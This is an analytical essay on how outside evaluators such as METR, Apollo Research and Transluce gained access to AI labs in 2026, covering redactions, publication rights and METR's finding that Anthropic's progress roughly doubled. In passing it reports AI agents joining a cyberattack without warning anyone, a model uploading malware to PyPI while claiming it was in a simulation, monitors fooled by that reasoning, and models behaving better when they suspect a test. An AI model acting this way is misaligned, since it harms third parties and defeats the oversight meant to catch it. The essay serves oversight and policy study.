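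The worry is reasonable, because OpenAI had no obligation to let the investigators in, and if a company suffers for being open about an incident, its competitors may keep theirs quiet. But readers can't tell which decisions the worry influenced. The investigators may have softened a sentence or replaced a damaging example with a duller one. They could have reduced this doubt by listing the kinds of changes they made because of the worry, even without revealing the original text.

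The published findings suggest that the report was not softened much. They describe hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly taking part in an attack, and say that none of them tried to warn anyone, whereas a company with full control of the text would probably have preferred a gentler account.

The narrow scope is a more serious problem, because it left out the subjects most likely to reveal mistakes by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day, 26 August. The investigators had not seen it beforehand or checked its claims, so their report is not an endorsement of OpenAI's.

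Withdrawing after the first visit would also have had a downside, because the public would have had to rely mainly on OpenAI and Hugging Face for an explanation. By staying, the investigators got more than four times as many transcripts. Their right to describe the terms of the investigation probably helped, because OpenAI had to choose between sharing more data and seeing them publicly report that most of the relevant activity was missing. This gave them some leverage over the quality of the data, but much less over which questions they could ask.

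### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July, while the investigators were on their first visit to OpenAI, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each model was working alone.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, mentioned plans for an independent review by METR. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic had already found a batch of transcripts that its original search of about 141,000 had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

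Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) announced on 9 September that the company had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the periods in which the incidents happened, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement would initially run for eight weeks, and both sides could agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

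These terms were better than OpenAI's in several ways. METR had eight weeks, compared with the two days planned under OpenAI's terms, and could look at earlier and later transcripts for signs of a broader pattern. The incidents were also much smaller, involving seven runs in total, each about 10 to 34 hours long, so investigators could read far more of the evidence themselves instead of leaving it to AI agents.

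When Anthropic announced the agreement, it did not say whether METR could run the models or search their training data. It also did not make clear whether the agreement covered a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted without authorisation during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had mentioned that incident when it first announced plans for a METR review, but left it out of the September assessment and said it would study it later.

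Anthropic's own findings are a good argument for outside investigation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it concluded that the models were biased towards this explanation despite considerable evidence that the internet they could reach was real. It also found them reckless in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

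In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and fifteen systems installed it. Anthropic later reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous.

Some of Anthropic's automated monitors made a mistake similar to that of OpenAI's analysis agents. In a test, new monitors that read a model's chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. METR will therefore also have to be careful about using AI to read these transcripts. Anthropic published the whole Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check its interpretation of that incident. The 30 short excerpts from OpenAI's agents don't allow such a check.

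Anthropic looked for the cause of the biased reasoning in its training but could not identify a single cause. It found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time in a simulated version of one kind of test, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the newer models may have become better at recognising a test. METR could examine whether they have, or whether they are safer.

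In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access. The new terms let METR publish independent assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This should give METR more freedom to report on the four incidents than it had after the Hugging Face attack.

METR has since published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the company's own risk report and was carried out under older terms. On 5 November, METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. If the first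 eight weeks of that investigation began when Anthropic announced it, they ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents yet.

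## September and October 2026: negotiating employee-level access and the right to publish

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whether or not its competitors did. The proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), would have the evaluators verify that the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

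Both companies also promised evaluators more freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". This was a big change for METR, because Anthropic had held a veto over METR's review in March and OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's text in June.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors act for a regulator with legal powers, but Gyges points out that METR's authority inside Anthropic would last only as long as Anthropic wanted.

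Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month, in a letter that more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed. The conditions were independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation.

### What the companies wanted in private

On 13 October, Reuters reported that the private negotiations had differed somewhat from the public promises. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

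The companies were worried that people working inside their offices would take valuable information to rivals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators who review several companies may pass on know-how inadvertently. Someone who has seen a training method fail at one company will find it hard to forget this while advising another.

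One of Reuters' sources described two precautions under discussion. Company employees might observe the embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one company might be barred from working at the others at the same time. Both would reduce leaks, but an employee is unlikely to be frank with METR while a colleague watches. A ban on working at two companies would make the companies harder to compare, and experienced evaluators are scarce. By November, METR had agreed to work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if the companies adopted such a ban, it can't have covered whole organisations.

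Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, a rival would like to know how a company trained its model to reason, and an evaluator needs the same information to decide whether to trust the model's chain of thought.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had previously worked with that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major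 redactions.

These replies contradict the anonymous sources less than they may seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and its position towards the others may have changed in the week before Reuters published. OpenAI denied wanting to approve full texts, but nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a broad right to redact can give a company almost as much control.

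### METR's terms and the case for public evidence

METR set out its position in *Our approach to risk assessment* on 14 October, the day after the Reuters story. According to Reuters, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and the limits of its access.

The lack of all three had weakened METR's earlier work, most obviously in the *Frontier Risk Report* exercise, which companies could leave without the public finding out. METR was asking only for the freedom to tell readers about redactions, not for an end to them.

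Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, had made a more ambitious argument on 25 September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An auditor compares a company's conduct or claims with a standard, and no settled standard exists for the risk of losing control of AI. The companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. When a model does well on tests of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught it to do well on those tests.

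Cotra concludes that evaluators should mainly produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. She gives three reasons:

- **Companies could learn from each other.** Competitors find it difficult, legally and socially, to exchange detailed information in private, so they study each other's published reports. These rarely contain enough detail for another company to try the same safety method.
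- **Outside scientists could take part in setting standards.** They would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees do from faster progress, so they would probably balance safety against speed differently.
- **Readers could judge the evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it investigated well or went easy on the company.

Her first reason conflicts with the companies' concern about trade secrets. If a report is detailed enough for a rival to copy a method, the company that paid to develop it loses its advantage. That company may then show evaluators less, or put less money into methods it can't keep to itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. A detailed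 account of how agents got past a company's monitors might help someone build agents that do the same, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. Anthropic's alternative is to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

These objections are much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A company gives away little by revealing how many incidents it has had, or how often its monitors missed misbehaviour that testers had planted, but a lot by publishing working instructions for evading a safeguard. Training methods are the hardest case, because they are valuable to rivals, but outside scientists would need them to judge whether a model has only learned to pass its tests. A private evaluator can look at such methods under a confidentiality agreement, but the scientists Cotra wants to involve would still not see them.

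Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible. The Hugging Face report had an appendix on methods, but the investigators did not publish their code or the prompts they gave their analysis agents. Even so, she thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. This seems optimistic, since she could read the transcripts and the public saw only short excerpts.

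### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the day after METR published its proposal. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

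Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model itself) remain off limits, according to Reuters. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, instead lists these as things Anthropic can have removed from a report, though both accounts may be true.

Withholding architecture from an evaluator matters more than withholding customer data or legal advice, which is fairly ordinary. METR relied on architectural information in its *Frontier Risk Report* to show that models had to write out any long reasoning. If the embedded team can't see a future model's architecture, it may have to take Anthropic's word on whether this is still true, and much of the team's other work depends on the answer.

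The right to dispute redactions is useful mainly because it makes unreasonable ones embarrassing. Suppose METR writes that Anthropic's monitors missed a quarter of the sabotage attempts in a test, and Anthropic insists on removing the figure. METR could tell readers that a number is missing and that it sees no good reason to remove it. Readers still wouldn't know whether the monitors had missed 2% or 60%, but they could ask Anthropic. They could keep this in mind when reading the findings METR published in early November on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research.

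METR said in a statement carried by Reuters that its report would openly describe "the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". If METR reports finding no serious problem, readers will then be able to see what it was able to examine.

METR is the only group known to have these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
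| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None announced in October |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

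Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, is also working with Anthropic. Its planned work includes testing models' abilities and checking whether they behave as intended. Anthropic announced in September that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. In October, Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

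Making new evaluators earn greater access makes some sense, since a company can't know in advance how well they will protect its secrets or understand its models. It is less clear why they should also have to earn the right to publish. A newcomer that misunderstands something can correct its draft after Anthropic comments on it, and Anthropic could redact dangerous biological details. Requiring approval gives an evaluator that hopes for promotion another reason not to offend Anthropic, at a stage when the public has little past work to judge the evaluator by.

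### Speaking to METR as to a colleague

Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. This may prove as important as the access to internal systems. Previously, an employee who took an unpublished test result to METR on their own initiative would have needed specific permission or risked breaking their confidentiality agreement. Now the company has in effect authorised some of these disclosures in advance, and the employee still decides what to raise.

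If the invented engineer Priya worked at Anthropic, she could take her question about the cyber tests to METR's desks and would not need Third Opinion. She could explain which records worried her, and METR could then look for them itself.

The encouragement may not cover everything an employee wants to report. Someone who thinks an executive has misled the board might reasonably wonder whether that is the kind of information alignment researchers normally share. Neither SB 53 nor the federal whistleblower bill would protect an employee for talking to METR. If Anthropic dismissed an employee who had done so, it would struggle to argue that the conversation was a breach of confidence, but the employee could not rely on either measure because of that conversation alone. After the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, Anthropic's staff would benefit from a precise written rule about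 what the permission covers.

Employees who have permission to speak to METR may still be unable to do so without their managers finding out. METR asked for private interviews on 14 October, but neither Reuters nor UA.News reports that Anthropic has promised to keep them confidential from management. Permission may be enough for an employee with a technical doubt, but one who wants to accuse their own manager also needs confidentiality.

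Anthropic's staff cannot easily speak to METR in confidence, because METR's team works in the company's offices on laptops the company issued. An employer can usually inspect messages on its own systems, and colleagues can see who is talking to whom. METR may also expose a source by following up with management.

Employee-level access partly solves this problem. Once METR knows where to look, it can often find a document itself and cite the document in its report instead of the person who mentioned it. It could also routinely interview many employees, so that an interview would not mark anyone as a complainant. Anthropic could help by promising in writing not to try to identify METR's sources, and by letting METR hold some conversations away from company devices.

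### What deeper access to models adds

An evaluator who can talk to staff still needs to test the models, and what they can learn depends greatly on how much of a model they can examine. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can prompt the model and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and fine-tune the model.

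They combine these with different amounts of information about the model to define three levels. They think the lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. The highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, might suit a model that is a major advance in ability, or one whose release depends on the results.

Deeper access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities that they would miss with prompts alone. It can also help them correct false alarms, because with more time and context they can repeat tests that gave surprising results. Evaluators have often had little time: Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note. A team that stays inside a company does not have to fit its work into the days before a release.

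Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives a more specific reason for greater access. Recent models often recognise when someone is testing them, and some behave better when they do. Apollo measured how often OpenAI's o3 secretly did something it shouldn't. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. This required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

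Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either, because a model can apparently suspect a test without writing so. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unwritten suspicion 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for written suspicion.

Apollo therefore argues that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access a company's internal evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. For example, if a company can suppress a model's awareness of testing by adjusting its activations, outsiders should be able to do so too. Apollo tests models for a living, so it would benefit from such a rule, but its experiment is good evidence that black-box tests can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's terms for METR are similar to Apollo's proposal, since they compare METR's access to an internal team's.

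Greater access also increases the risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters may learn to get around them. A malicious evaluator could use a version without the usual safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Even the probabilities a model assigns to individual words can reveal its size and parts of its design, so it may be hard to give evaluators a close look inside a model while keeping its architecture secret.

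Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with precautions common in other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access to only the information a task requires, logs of which files people open, and secure rooms for reading documents on site. The theft of METR's key from a researcher's own server in March is a good reason to do such work on the developer's machines. But the logs would also let the developer see what its evaluators were investigating, perhaps soon after an employee had given them a tip. Companies would also need staff to run these systems, and people with the right experience may already be busy.

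### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California sued the company over safety around the same time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

OpenAI chose four assessors:

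- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to undermine the measures meant to keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
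- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of its monitoring.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

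Assessors will see material that outsiders rarely do, including unreleased models, intermediate versions from training, source code and monitoring records. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, the phrase Altman had used. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but METR's assignment is narrower. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although this was the first job on Amodei's list.

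OpenAI's rules for talking to staff are very different from Anthropic's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't take a complaint about OpenAI to Apollo in private. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

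Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an employee may misremember or know only part of the story. But to ask for the attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, which may reveal who said it. If OpenAI attests, the public gets an official company statement in place of the employee's frank remark, and official statements are the easiest kind of evidence to fake. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

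The publication terms are more generous in other respects. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions, and will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public has no other way to check.

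Altman pledged employee-like access, but these agreements don't provide it. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Starting with a pilot is fair, and Transluce and OpenAI already plan a broader assessment for early 2027. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in dispute with OpenAI, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce later published are consistent with his account.

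Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House accord, which calls for independent evaluation. It sets no rules for how evaluators should work or what they may publish, so a company could comply without giving outsiders employee-level access.

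## November 2026: publishing conclusions when the evidence is redacted

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, largely because it was using AI to do the research. METR published this conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, which Anthropic had redacted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns a possible feedback loop. If a model speeds up AI research, the company gets a better model sooner, and that model may speed up the research even more. METR worries that extreme and risky abilities could then appear suddenly, leaving little time to check whether the new models are safe.

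### What METR examined

METR's staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on its training methods, computing power, headcount and code output. The Indian Express reports that three of these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, under an agreement that excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

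*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore ran no experiments on them and relied on Anthropic's records and on people who could explain them. It relied especially on two researchers who, it believed, knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration, and who gave it a great deal of time. But METR acknowledged that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow", and Anthropic declined a few of its data requests.

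Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the split. Readers know that Anthropic dropped the check, but not what it would have found.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

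### Twice as fast at what?

The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make nearly as much progress on the index in one year as it used to make in two, which is different from having models that are twice as capable.

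Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These models, released internally to Anthropic's staff since Claude Mythos, also make a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely, though there are only a few of them. The public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the old pace of progress.

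The confidence interval makes the figure look more certain than it is. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or other assumptions. When METR changed the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty, among other things, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

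Also, Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later progress look more dramatic. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was only 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR's broader conclusion, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, also draws on evidence the public can't see. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the conclusion, but some disagreed. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

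The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", such as programming problems whose answers a computer can check. AI may be improving more slowly at work where a good answer is hard to define. METR also considered the opposite possibility, since AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in the real world.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number for their own work in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that.

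METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a person can do their own job much faster without the company moving much faster. Suppose a research project takes 20 days, of which 10 are programming and 10 are waiting for a training run to finish. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the project still takes nearly 11 days, so the team finishes less than twice as fast. The team may also spend the time it saves on ideas that don't work.

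People seem to know that speed and value differ. In a survey about AI tools, published in May by METR (2026), respondents said the tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (all medians). These answers may still be too high.

The interviews explain more than the polls do. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

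METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that the acceleration wasn't caused by Anthropic increasing its training compute more quickly, but the 80% figure is much less certain. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that the speedup began at about the time Claude became able to program for hours on its own. The timing fits METR's explanation, but Anthropic was also hiring and changing its methods, so it may have sped up for several reasons.

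People were still directing the research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. But researchers told METR they were seeing early signs of such contributions.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its most general conclusions about risk.

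In a table, METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny summarises the forbidden items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The comparison below of what METR saw and what it could say is based partly on METR's summary of its access, which thezvi quotes at length. That summary replaces a more detailed description that Anthropic redacted.

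| Subject | What Anthropic showed METR | What METR could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Models' abilities | Scores for internal models, with sample tasks | The trend in AECI scores, with estimates of uncertainty |
| Algorithms | Data on past gains in efficiency | That it had seen estimates of progress, but not the estimates |
| Training compute | Figures for many kinds of training | That faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration |
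| Bottlenecks | Detailed information that changed METR's view several times | That it saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident |
| Forecasts | Predicted results for a future model | That forecasts existed, but not what they were |
| Staff's experience | About 15 interviews, and internal surveys | Some quotations, and the average from the Slack polls |

The row on bottlenecks probably matters most for the future. AI can keep speeding up its own development only if no other limit, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, holds the work back. METR looked for such limits and found none that seemed likely to stop progress within a year. But METR changed its mind several times, and a reader would want to know why, and whether one more document might have changed it again.

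The table makes the missing evidence easier to notice and ask for. The gaps were much larger than those in the *Frontier Risk Report*, though METR described them more specifically. METR said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. It also said that its report did not achieve transparency about evidence, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

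### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a public reply the same day. The full text appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

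McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to form them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he thought it would be wrong to publish exactly what was driving the speedup, because the information was commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff, and said Anthropic thought it had made the right choice but was still weighing it.

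The roadmap argument is strong for some of the evidence. If a table showed that AI had tripled progress in one stage of training and done nothing for another, rivals would know where to put their researchers. The argument is weaker for summary figures, such as METR's range of estimates for overall progress in algorithms. Those figures would show that Anthropic was moving quickly, which rivals already know from the AECI trend, but not how it was doing so. Outsiders can't tell how much of the removed evidence was of each kind.

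METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so the lack of sharper criticism doesn't prove that METR thought the redactions were reasonable.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. How this would have affected what it chose to remove is unclear, because investors might welcome news of fast progress but worry about a crossed safety threshold.

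### Older terms than October's

The arrangement that included these redaction rights was separate from the agreement for METR's embedded team, which Anthropic had announced on 15 October and which allowed only narrowly defined redactions. McCandlish said that the work on acceleration had started well before Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and was not part of that commitment. The two arrangements overlapped for about two weeks.

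One part of METR's newer approach did apply. METR said that, in line with the position it had published on 14 October, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The public therefore learned a lot about how much Anthropic had removed, even though Anthropic could remove anything.

It is hard to say how much more METR could have published under the October terms. Accounts of that agreement name customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as grounds for redaction. An estimate of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. But Anthropic's October announcement also gave training and compute as examples of commercially sensitive information. If Anthropic redacts those too, a future report by the embedded team could have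 many of the same gaps, though the team could dispute them in public.

### The review of Anthropic's August risk report

METR used its access for a second publication on 5 November, a review of Anthropic's second risk report, which had come out on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the risk report covered the period to 15 July and disclosed Model 2, which the company did not plan to release.

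Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. It was less sure of this than before, because its models now did so well on its best tests that it could learn little from the scores, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In May, METR had already found Anthropic's argument on the same subject inadequate.

The August dispute was about an early warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching that point, Anthropic planned to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

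METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

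The public statement may have been literally correct, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure acceleration this precisely, and many readers would have imagined a larger gap. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference, so catching it is one of the clearest benefits of METR's access.

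METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because such a threshold is supposed to come before the danger, while there is still time to prepare.

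Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold also depends on whether it counts all progress or only AI's contribution. If the company is moving at twice its old speed, it has reached the threshold when all progress counts. But if AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would bring the company to about 1.8 times its old speed, just short of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the acceleration report and Anthropic's policy, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

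McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications. The filing lends some support to METR's judgement, although it concerns a later date and different models from those METR reviewed.

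### How much is a verdict worth?

A reader who can't see the evidence has to decide how much to trust the assessor. The following numbers are invented and don't reflect METR's accuracy.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has crossed its threshold. An assessor examines secret evidence and announces that it has. To work out what the reader should now believe, imagine 1,000 companies with the same 30% chance, of which 300 have crossed.

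A fairly reliable assessor announces "crossed" for 80% of the 300 companies that have crossed and 20% of the 700 that haven't, which makes 240 correct announcements and 140 false alarms. Since 240 of the 380 announcements are correct, the reader's belief that the company has crossed should rise from 30% to 63%. If the rates are 60% and 40%, there are 180 correct announcements and 280 false alarms, and the reader's belief should rise only to 39%.

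Both assessors could publish exactly the same sentence. The direction of an assessor's mistakes matters as well as their number, as two more invented assessors show:

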